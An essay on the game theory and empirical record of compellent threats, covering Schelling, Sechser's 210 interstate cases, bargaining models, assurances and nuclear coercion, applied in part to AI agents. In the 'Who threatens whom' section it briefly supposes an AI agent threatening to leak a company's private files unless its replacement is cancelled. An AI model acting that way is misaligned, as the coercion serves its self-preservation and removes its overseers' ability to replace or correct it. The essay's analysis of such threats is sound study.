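# Threats and compellence between AI agents and the humans they bargain with

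## What is a compellent threat?

A compellent threat is a demand that someone change what they are doing or give something up, backed by a promise of harm if they refuse. Examples include a kidnapper's ransom note, a union's notice that it will strike unless wages rise, and a government's ultimatum to its neighbour to pull troops back by Sunday. The party making the threat is the threatener, and the party facing it is the target.

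Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when economists and political scientists used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to understand how nuclear-armed governments could coerce each other. Philosophers came to the subject through questions about when a threat invalidates someone's consent or excuses what they did, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the nuclear standoff helped to draw them in from the 1970s on. The game theory assumes little about the parties beyond preferences and some ability to predict each other, so it is easy to apply to AI agents. These are programs that can send messages, spend money and negotiate with some independence, usually on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among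 advanced AI systems starts from the standard models of threats between people and states.

### The parts of a threat

A threat needs more than a demand and a harm to work. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target has to see the harm as depending on its own behaviour, so it has to know both what will bring the harm on and what will prevent it. Every threat therefore carries an assurance, an often unspoken promise that the threatener will leave the target alone if it complies. For example, "One more step and I shoot" will not stop someone who expects to be shot anyway.

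Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same 1966 book, gives examples of threats with a part missing. In a film, a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is, and the mate laughs because a man with a cut throat can't tell them. Carrying out the threat would destroy what the captain demanded. In Schelling's own home, a hint of his anger was having some effect on one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." The harm had come before the demand, so good behaviour could no longer prevent it.

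A threat made in bad faith still counts as a threat. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened military force if it did not. The collection includes demands from leaders who may have been bluffing and from leaders who may have meant to attack whatever the answer was, because insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight. At the time, the target has to guess whether refusing will bring an attack and whether complying will prevent one.

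### Compelling and deterring

Someone who makes a deterrent threat threatens harm if the target does something it has not yet done. Schelling coined "compellence" for threats meant to make the target act, because "coercion" covers both kinds and "compulsive" already meant something else. If I park my car across your lane to keep you from driving through, I don't need to do anything more, and you decide whether we collide. If I am already parked there and you threaten to ram me unless I move, you still decide whether we collide, so I can sit and wait. To make me move, you would have to drive so fast that you could no longer stop, while leaving me enough time to start my engine and get out of the way.

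Schelling drew most of his reasons for thinking compellence harder than deterrence from that asymmetry. Deterrence involves setting up a threat and waiting, whereas compellence usually means starting something that becomes harmless only if the target responds. Often the threatener has to keep inflicting the punishment until the target acts, so it must be a punishment the threatener can also endure for that long. A huge bomb attached to a tripwire can deter someone from crossing it, because the bomb never goes off if the threat works, but it is a poor way to make someone move.

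A compellent threat such as "get out of the way" also needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat such as "if you cross the line" does not. The deadline has to give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand is also vaguer, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. Assurances are harder to prove as well. A deterrer proves its assurance every day that it does not shoot, but a threatener who says "move back a mile and I will not then try for a second mile" has no evidence to offer except, perhaps, a long record of keeping its word.

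Schelling's last reason is that giving in to a compellent threat is harder to disguise than giving in to a deterrent one. China never had to admit that American threats kept it off Taiwan, since it could keep saying that it would act in its own good time, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. A compellent threat can thus make the concession it demands harder to make. Schelling saw this as a reason to sometimes keep demands vague or private, though that conflicts with the need to tell the target what will satisfy you. I doubt there is a general rule for how vague a demand should be.

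The Cuban crisis also shows a way around some of these difficulties. American warnings against putting missiles on the island had failed, and in October 1962 President Kennedy needed the Soviet Union to remove them. A blockade could not remove them by force, but it allowed the navy to wait and left the last clear chance to turn aside with Soviet captains, whom Moscow could still reach by radio. Schelling thought it fortunate that a compellent threat with so many of the static qualities of deterrence was available.

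Later writers gave more reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects them. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike giving in to a deterrent one, invites further predation. Robert Art emphasized humiliation, which stirs a target's passions. Others appealed to loss aversion, the human tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Posen's point is close to Schelling's about the second mile, and Art's is close to Schelling's about conspicuous submission. Loss aversion is a finding about human psychology and may not hold for AI agents. Scholars did little to test these ideas for a long time. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". He departs from Schelling on deadlines, since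 real compellent threats rarely state one.

Whether a threat is deterrent or compellent depends on what one takes the status quo to be. In the 1950s the United States threatened China over Taiwan. Americans saw this as deterrence, but the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that from Beijing it looked like an attempt to force China to accept an unnatural division of the country. Sechser defines the status quo by the material facts on the day of the threat, regardless of who has the better claim. This makes the data consistent, but it means that a state that has just seized an island and warns its owner to stay away counts as a deterrer.

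### Threats, warnings and offers

Some announcements of harm are only forecasts. A shopkeeper who says she will cut her prices if her rival does is describing what would then be in her interest. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats such a statement as merely a communication of one's own incentives, and it can be called a "warning". A driver who promises to ram any car that does not give way, by contrast, has no reason to ram anyone, even after the other driver refuses. He gains by making the threat but would lose by carrying it out. Extortion is a compellent threat of this sort, to do something that appeals to the threatener only as a way to extract a concession.

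An offer promises a benefit, while a threat promises harm. The lecture notes *credible commitments* add a practical difference, which is that a threat burdens its maker when it fails and a promise does so when it succeeds. Telling threats from offers requires a baseline, because a threat proposes to make the target worse off than that baseline if it does not comply.

The modern discussion of coercion starts with the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Roughly, on Nozick's account, one person coerces another by threatening a consequence that makes some action substantially less attractive, with the aim of preventing it, and the other person holds back for that reason. Offers do not normally coerce, so it matters whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, and that depends on the baseline it is compared with. As Maximilian Kiener explains in his encyclopedia entry *Coercion*,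 Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline (what would normally be expected to happen) from a moral one (what morality requires to happen). The two agree in the case of a mugger, because people normally do not shoot strangers who keep their wallets, and they ought not to.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on whether it is compared with what normally happens or with what ought to happen, as a case from Nozick shows. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave could escape a beating he would otherwise get, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating or owning him. Nozick's answer was to use whichever of the two the recipient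 prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

That gives the right verdict here, but critics have objected to letting the recipient's preferences decide. The expected baseline also has problems. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) reports Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they had come to expect, but he has surely just made them a poorer offer. Other philosophers, Kiener notes, doubt that the distinction between threats and offers matters so much. David Zimmerman held that an offer coerces if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers bad wages to someone he prevents from working elsewhere. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg counted the offer as coercive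 even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation.

The label may not matter for a single decision, because the slave makes the same comparison between the task and the beating whether he calls the proposal a threat or an offer. But it matters a great deal to anyone with a general rule of refusing threats and accepting offers, because they can't apply the rule without a baseline. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, and suggests as a default "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". This default works well for the mugger but badly for an owner who enjoys the beatings, because it would class that owner's proposal as trade.

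Schelling remarked that compellent punishment often has to begin before the target yields. Once a siege has started, hunger is expected, so a promise to lift the siege looks like an offer to anyone who takes the siege as the baseline. From here on, the baseline is therefore what would have happened without either the proposal or any harm begun only to support it. Some cases are still awkward. For example, it is unclear whether an operator who tells an AI agent to cooperate or be shut down is threatening it, because the operator may be entitled to shut it down anyway.

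### A worked example

Suppose a threatener and a target care only about money. The threatener demands something that would cost the target $30,000 and bring the threatener $30,000. If the target refuses, the threatener can inflict a harm that costs the target $50,000, at a cost to itself of $10,000.

The game has three moves. The threatener first decides whether to make the threat, and if it does not, nothing happens. If it does, the target complies or refuses. Compliance ends the game, assuming the threatener keeps its assurance. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. A post on *extortion and trade negotiations* uses much the same game tree.

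| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---:|---:|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target complies | +30 | −30 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −10 | −50 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

After a refusal, the threatener loses 10 if it carries out the threat and nothing if it backs down, and harming the target would no longer gain it anything. If it decides afresh at that point, it backs down. A target who foresees this refuses, so a threatener who expects the refusal has nothing to gain by making the threat.

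Game theorists call this way of reasoning subgame perfection. A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. "Threaten, and punish any refusal" paired with "comply" is a Nash equilibrium, because the target would lose 50 by refusing and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment. Subgame perfection also requires each plan to be the best one from every later point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach. The plan to punish does not meet this requirement, because once the target has refused, the threatener does better by not punishing. The Effective Altruism Foundation states the general result that rational agents in a one-shot game of this kind never carry out threats, because the threats are not credible.

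People do not reliably behave this way. The Foundation compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Responders typically reject unfair splits at their own expense, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat after it has failed. Repeated dealings can also make threats believable, as can an advance commitment that rules out or penalizes backing down.

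A real target will seldom be sure what will happen if it refuses. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the printed version of a 1959 lecture, presents this problem as a matrix in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg noted that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off, so the threatener must make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) offers a way to work out how plausible that is, although it addresses a different question. It asks how likely Soviet planners would have to think an American nuclear attack was before they preferred striking first to waiting. Ellsberg called the probability at which they would be indifferent the "critical risk".

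The same calculation applies to the example. Let *q* be the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. The target loses 30 for certain if it complies and 50*q* on average if it refuses. It should therefore comply when 50*q* is greater than 30, or *q* is above 30/50 = 0.6, and refuse when *q* is below 0.6.

This assumes that the target will avoid the harm if it complies. If the target thinks there is a chance *r* that the harm will come anyway, its expected loss from complying is 30 + 50*r*, and the condition becomes *q* − *r* > 0.6. Doubt about the assurance therefore weakens the threat exactly as much as an equal doubt about the punishment. At *r* = 0.4, the target gains nothing by complying even if punishment for refusal is certain. Posen's worry about further demands has a similar effect. If the target is certain it will be punished for refusing, but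 thinks the chance of having to give up another 30 later is above two thirds, it does better to take the loss of 50 now.

A threatener that has committed itself must punish any refusal. If the target complies with probability *p*, the threatener gains 30*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10 on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.25. So a committed threatener can profit even if most of its targets refuse. If it threatens a hundred targets and thirty comply, it gains 900 from those thirty, loses 700 by punishing the others, and ends up 200 ahead. The targets lose 4,400 in total.

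A threatener who can still back down does not face this threshold, because in the example it loses nothing if its bluff fails. But for that reason, the target has little reason to believe the threat. The risk of losing 10 is part of what the threatener must accept to be taken seriously.

Both thresholds depend on the stakes. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will do it is above 0.1, while Alice, once committed, needs a chance of compliance above one third. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she carries out her threat, her cost of carrying it out rises to $2,500. She then needs a chance of compliance above 0.71.

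### Who threatens whom

The arithmetic is the same for people and machines, but the numbers stand for different things depending on who is bargaining. An AI agent may threaten to publish a company's private files unless the company cancels plans to replace it. A human may also threaten an AI agent, as when a customer tells a shop's automated assistant that he will post a string of false reviews unless it grants a refund it should not grant. Here the shop would bear the loss of 50, and whether the assistant gives that loss any weight depends on how its developers trained it.

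An AI agent may also threaten another AI agent when each is acting for humans. For example, a supplier's agent may tell a buyer's agent that deliveries will stop halfway through a contract unless the price goes up. Schelling pointed out in 1956 that using an agent changes the bargaining. An agent with instructions it cannot alter may hold a position that its principal would have abandoned, and an agent with its own incentives may carry out a threat that its principal would have dropped. His example was insurance companies, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can because they have a reputation to maintain for future accidents. When both sides use AI agents, the two principals bear the 30, the 50 and the 10, and they may hear of the threat only after their agents have dealt with it.

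## When do compellent threats succeed?

Most of the systematic evidence on compellent threats comes from governments, which often threaten each other in public and leave records. Sechser found his 210 cases in existing databases of international crises and disputes, other scholars' case studies, and encyclopedic histories of conflict. He kept only threats by one state against another, excluding threats against rebels and terrorist groups. He also dropped threats between countries already at war, and demands the target would have had to guess, since a threat may fail because the target misunderstood it.

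Each case has a single target, so the Soviet threat against Britain and France over Suez in 1956 counts as two cases. A list of demands counts as one case if a single threat of force backed it, as with the long list Japan gave China in 1936. The quarrels over German reparations after the First World War count as several cases because Britain and France made a new threat of force with each demand.

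Sechser then recorded whether the target complied in full, in part or not at all, and counted only full compliance as success. A threat fails if the threatener has to take what it wants by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the American threat failed, even though the war that followed drove Iraq out. A threat also fails if the target complies later for other reasons. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the threat of force had faded by then, so that threat counts as a failure too.

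By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41.4%) succeeded. Sechser cites higher success rates for deterrent threats made to protect another country, 59% in a study by Paul Huth and 50% in one by Vesna Danilovic. These figures fit Schelling's view that compelling is harder than deterring, but the comparison is tentative because governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

Success rates also differed a good deal between groups of threats:

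| Group of threats | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threatener spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spends less | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilizes or displays force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| No display of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
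| Threatener is a democracy | 26 of 65 | 40.0% |
| Threatener is not a democracy | 61 of 145 | 42.1% |

The figures on spending and nuclear weapons are surprising, because a target has more to fear from a strong threatener and one would expect it to give in more often. The figures on democracies do not support the well-known theory that democracies' threats are more believable because voters punish leaders who back down in public.

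### Why stronger threateners seem to do worse

These are all correlations. Sechser compared each factor with the outcome without controlling for the others, and offered the results as preliminary checks.

The nuclear comparison shows how far such a check can mislead. Its 177 threats without a nuclear advantage include those of the 1920s and 1930s, when nobody had the bomb. *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Kroenig, Noel and Krieger, 2014) used the same data but counted only threats since 1945. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (20%) and other states in 16 of 69 (23%). The samples do not match exactly, since the 49 include seven threats against states with smaller nuclear arsenals. Still, the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to three, so most of the original gap probably reflects a difference between the interwar years and the nuclear age.

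Governments also choose whom to threaten. In 78% of the pairs of states in Sechser's data, the threatener outspent the target. A weak state that threatens a stronger one probably has a reason to expect success, such as knowing that its target cares little about the issue. The 28 successes out of 47 are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if weak states threatened strong ones at random.

This is a selection effect. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used the idea to argue against the conventional view that threats work better the more power or interests favour the side making them. Suppose a great power has an alliance with a small country. Everyone knows about the alliance before any crisis begins, so a state that fears the great power never challenges the small country. The states that do are unusually determined. Among the crises that historians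 can observe, alliances may therefore be correlated with failed deterrence, even if they prevented many other crises from starting.

Kroenig and colleagues tried to take account of the threats that nobody made. Nuclear-armed states attempted compellence about once in every 1,000 opportunities and succeeded about once in 5,000. Other states attempted it about once in 16,000 and succeeded about once in 69,000. Nuclear weapons look very useful by this measure because their owners attempt compellence more often, but those owners include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had forces and interests worldwide and would have had more disputes even without nuclear weapons. The reply is that the same countries behave differently depending on whom they face, since no nuclear-armed state in the data threatened one with a larger arsenal. But each of the two superpowers faced at most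 one state with a larger arsenal.

### The size of the demand

A threatener also chooses how much to ask for. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted territory from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, uses the case to show why this choice is difficult. More land and bases would make the city safer, but larger demands gave the Finns more reason to fight. Stalin's negotiators tried to find the limit, at one point going over a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" Finland refused the Soviet demands, and perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed. Finland eventually ceded more than Stalin had first demanded.

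A simplified model, somewhat different from Sechser's model below, shows the trade-off. The target holds a prize worth 1, and the threatener demands a share *x* of it. If the target refuses, they fight a war for the whole prize, which the threatener wins with probability *p*. The war costs the threatener *k* and the target *c*. The threatener knows only that *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *C*.

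The target keeps 1 − *x* if it complies and expects 1 − *p* − *c* if it fights, so it complies when *c* is at least *x* − *p*. Let *d* stand for *x* − *p*, the amount by which the demand exceeds what the threatener could expect to win by force. The chance of compliance is then 1 − *d*/*C*. The threatener receives *p* + *d* if the target complies and *p* − *k* on average if it does not, which gives an expected gain of

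*p* + *d*(1 − *d*/*C*) − *kd*/*C*.

Raising *d* slightly changes the gain by 1 − (2*d* + *k*)/*C* per unit, so the gain is greatest where that rate is zero, at *d* = (*C* − *k*)/2. The best demand is therefore *p* + (*C* − *k*)/2, and the target accepts it with probability 1/2 + *k*/(2*C*). This holds as long as *k* is smaller than *C* and the demand is no more than the whole prize.

| *p* | *C* | *k* | Best demand | Chance of acceptance | Threatener's expected gain |
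|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 62.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 52.5% | 0.590 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 62.5% | 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 56.3% | 0.653 |

In the first row, the threatener could demand 0.5 and be sure of getting it, but it does better on average by demanding 0.65 and accepting a 37.5% chance of war. In the second row, war would harm the threatener less, so it demands more. The target refuses more often, but the threatener is still better off than in the first row. In the third row, the threatener is more likely to win a war, but the chance of acceptance does not change because it uses the whole advantage to demand more. In the last row, it can hurt the target more, and again its threats fail more often while its expected gain rises.

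So a low success rate can be a sign of strength. A game theorist's post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva illustrates this with two imaginary challengers, one of which would win 80% of a disputed territory in a war and the other 20%. The stronger one demands 90% of the territory and the weaker one 30%. Each risks rejection, and the defender accepts half the time. Even 500 crises of each kind would show no difference in success rates, though the strong challenger gets far more land. Measuring the leverage that power brings would require knowing how much each side ends up with. Sechser's data record whether a demand concerned territory, policy, leadership or reparations, but not how large it was.

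In this small model, a threatener who chooses well never fails more than half the time, but real threats failed in 58.6% of Sechser's cases. The model's limit comes partly from its assumption that every value of *c* is equally likely. Real threats also fail more often because governments misjudge each other, and because some make demands they expect the target to reject, to create a pretext for war.

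Sechser's own model keeps the prize and the costly war but has only two types of target. War costs a tough target *t* and a weak target a larger amount, *w*. The threatener knows the probability τ that the target is tough. If it knew the type for certain, it would demand exactly as much as that type would concede, and there would be no wars. As it is, it has two sensible demands to choose from. Both types accept the safe demand, *p* + *t*. Only a weak target accepts the risky demand, *p* + *w*, and a tough one fights, which leaves the threatener with *p* − *k*. The risky demand is the better choice when

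τ < (*w* − *t*)/(*w* + *k*).

If *t* is 0.1, *w* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. If *k* falls to 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.625. A threatener who thinks there is a 55% chance that the target is tough will play safe in the first case and gamble in the second.

This leads to Sechser's first counterintuitive hypothesis, that greater military power makes threats more likely to fail. Power lowers the threatener's cost of war. Sechser also assumes that it raises the costs of both types of target in proportion, which widens the gap between the safe demand and the risky one and makes the risky one more attractive. If all values of τ are equally likely to begin with, the overall chance of failure is half the square of the threshold. In the example, it rises from 12.5% to 19.5% as *k* falls.

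The second hypothesis is that threats succeed more often against targets believed to be highly resolved, meaning willing to bear the costs of conflict. Most writers on coercion expect the opposite. But a threatener who believes the target is probably highly resolved makes a demand that even a highly resolved target would accept, so giving in does not show that the target lacks resolve.

Sechser also considers the case where a second dispute may follow, over a stake that is worth δ to both sides at the outset. A weak target may then refuse the first demand to appear tough in the second dispute. To get a weak target to accept, the threatener has to lower its risky demand from *p* + *w* to *p* + *w* − δ(*w* − *t*). With *p* and δ both at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the demand drops from 0.8 to 0.7. A threatener who could rule out a second demand could therefore ask for more in the first.

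Neither model allows counteroffers, and Sechser warns that bargaining results are sensitive to such rules. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studied bargaining in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding a fight. In that setting, a high demand can itself make a state look more willing to fight for a good outcome, and such signalling often lowers the risk of war. If real negotiations are more like Trager's model, asking for more may hurt the threatener less than the numbers above imply.

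### Cheap threats

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain gave another reason why powerful states' threats fail. The United States has made force easier to use by relying on volunteers, contractors, drones and allies, and by borrowing to pay for wars. She argued that this has made American threats less informative. Only a serious government would make a threat that required a large sacrifice, but a government may make one that requires almost none even when it cares little about the issue. The target therefore learns nothing from such a threat about whether the United States would persist in a long fight.

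Chamberlain tested this by comparing American threats during the Cold War, when she thinks force was expensive, with later ones. She found success rates of 55% and 25%. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these rates come from only 11 and 8 cases, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.198 in a standard test). He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

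- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly sent China a secret nuclear ultimatum through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Nehru denied passing it on, and China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
- In 1970, the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syria was invading Jordan. Their purpose was to deter the Soviet Union from interfering, and it was mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance that stopped the Syrian tanks.
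- In 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong. It had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier, and a threat that the threatener has to carry out is hardly a successful one.

Counting these three cases as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%, about the same as the later rate. Sechser does not insist that all three were failures, but they are too ambiguous to show that American threats were especially successful during the Cold War.

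Sechser also finds the theory itself puzzling. If force really is cheap for the United States, its adversaries have little reason to doubt that it will use force. Chamberlain answers that they expect it to bomb for a while and then leave. But a long ground war is not cheap. In 2011, President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi knew quite well how far the United States would go. Sechser thinks American signals in such cases have been too clear.

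I find this criticism persuasive as far as the evidence goes, but cheap threats may still fail more often. In the small model above, cutting the threatener's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, even though nobody doubts that the threatener will fight. So even good evidence that cheap threats fail more often would not settle whether Chamberlain's mechanism is the right one. Phil Haun and other scholars whom Sechser lists think US threats fail because the United States demands too much, often regime change or valuable home territory. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to compare cheap and costly threats that made equally large demands.

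### Displays of force

Threats that came with troop movements or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded four times as often as threats that did not. Selection may again explain some of the difference, since a government that makes a threat on the off chance that it works will not bother to mobilize. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because Sechser counted displays that followed the threat, and a target that gives in at once leaves no time for one.

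Mobilizing troops might make a compellent threat more effective for two reasons. It might commit the threatener politically, because a leader who has publicly sent troops to the border would look foolish bringing them home with nothing. It might also make the threatener more likely to win a fight. Post and Sechser compared these explanations in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, using new data on threats in international crises. They confirmed that mobilization makes compellent threats more effective, and concluded that it probably does so by changing the local balance of military power. They found little evidence that the political effects were responsible.

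The small model suggests how this could be consistent with the finding that strong states do no better than weak ones. A threatener with *p* = 0.5 demands 0.65, and the target accepts with a probability of 62.5%. If the threatener then moves troops to the border, raising *p* to 0.6, and keeps the same demand, the chance of acceptance rises to 87.5%. Power added after the demand is set makes the target more likely to accept, whereas a threatener that had that power from the start would have demanded more.

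Mobilization also costs money whether or not a war follows. Branislav Slantchev's *Military coercion in interstate crises* (2005) models both this expense and the better chance of winning that mobilization brings. Models with only one kind of signal had ruled out bluffing, but in Slantchev's model a state may sometimes mobilize as a bluff. A target that sees troops at the border learns somewhat more about how a war would go than about whether there will be one.

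### Assurances

The target of a threat has to judge both what will happen if it refuses and whether the threatener will leave it alone if it complies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that scholars have neglected the second question, and that it helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states.

One theory is that power makes threats more credible and assurances less so. A strong threatener has the means to punish a refusal, but also to make another demand after the target has complied. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, built by keeping agreements and leaving compliant targets alone. Such a reputation should make its assurances more credible without weakening its threats.

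American dealings with Iraq and Libya illustrate the argument. In 2002 and 2003, Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands about weapons if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Gaddafi asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him. Eight years later, the United States intervened militarily against his government, which probably made later American assurances of this kind less credible.

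Cebul and colleagues tested the theory in March 2018 with a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story explain that the phrase means provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

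The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand and if it complied. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

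| Effect on average answers | China militarily superior | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credibility of the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| Credibility of the assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.01. A record of restraint made China's assurance more believable and did not change how believable its threat was, as the theory predicts. With other characteristics held at their averages, this record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. This effect is fairly modest, but respondents had only one past episode to judge by.

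The result for power supports the theory less. Chinese superiority weakened the assurance, but it strengthened the threat by about twice as much, so respondents became less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this effect could reverse for a threatener whose threats people already believe, since more power would then add little to the threat and still weaken the assurance. That seems reasonable, but the experiment did not show it. The experiment also held China's demand fixed. In the small bargaining model, targets facing a fixed demand also give in more readily to a stronger threatener. The experiment is therefore compatible with the idea that strong states fail largely because they ask for more.

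The survey asked ordinary citizens about someone else's islands, so its results may not carry over to a cabinet deciding whether to go to war. Cebul and colleagues expect the effects to run in the same direction among policymakers, who are better at anticipating an opponent's next move, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

They also disagree with Sechser about why targets resist. Sechser argues that a target may refuse in order to look tough and deter later demands. They argue that it may refuse because it expects later demands whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has.

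### Nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons can inflict almost unlimited harm, so they are a good test of whether the power to do more harm makes a threat more effective. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, argues that for compellence it mostly does not. An army can seize a disputed city, so a target that expects to lose it anyway may as well hand it over, but a nuclear strike would destroy the city. The threatener could instead threaten something else, such as the target's capital, but carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and hostile alliances over a dispute in which its own survival is rarely at stake.

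If a nuclear threat were carried out, the target's loss (50 in the first worked example) and the threatener's loss (10) would both be very large. Such a threat is close to pure extortion, because carrying it out usually gains the threatener nothing. A threat to invade is often different, because the invader may get what it demanded.

Nuclear weapons can matter even when the threat is conventional. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat between nuclear powers can succeed if the threatener could carry out a limited conventional operation successfully, and if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to deter the target from escalating after a limited defeat.

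In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a January 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser object that the statistical studies on both sides count threats by states that own nuclear weapons, though hardly any of those were threats to use them. Of 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, they found only six that involved even an implicit nuclear threat. In their own search, they found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded: the American threat to keep dropping atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American nuclear alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

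The 30% success rate for nuclear threats is lower than the 41.4% for military threats in general, but Downes and Glaser focus more on whether the target expected the threat. A target that could foresee a nuclear threat had chances to give in earlier. The states still in such a crisis when the threat is made tend to be well matched in strength and determination, so neither predicts who will yield, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. When the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, the target has to take into account nuclear weapons it had not considered, so a nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), keeps this distinction.

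Some threats failed for simpler reasons. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war. He wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without the American public noticing, so he kept it limited, which made it look like a bluff. He also did not clearly link it to any demand, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose.

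Ten cases are very few, and scholars do not agree on all of them. Sechser counts the Soviet threat against France over Suez in 1956 as a success, because France complied. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure, because they think Britain and France very likely withdrew for other reasons. Counting it as a success would raise Downes and Glaser's success rate from 30% to 40%.

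## How does precommitment give a threat force, and what if both sides commit?

The threat in the worked example is empty because the threatener can still back down, and it would do better if it couldn't. Schelling built his 1956 essay around the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. A precommitment is a way to bind oneself in advance.

### Giving up options

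Schelling's simplest case is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this value, so the buyer can't easily claim that he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so his claim has become true. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price.

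A threatener can do the same, for example by signing a contract to pay an outsider $15,000 if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat.

| After a refusal, the threatener | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---:|---:|
| carries out the threat | −10 | −10 |
| backs down | 0 | −15 |

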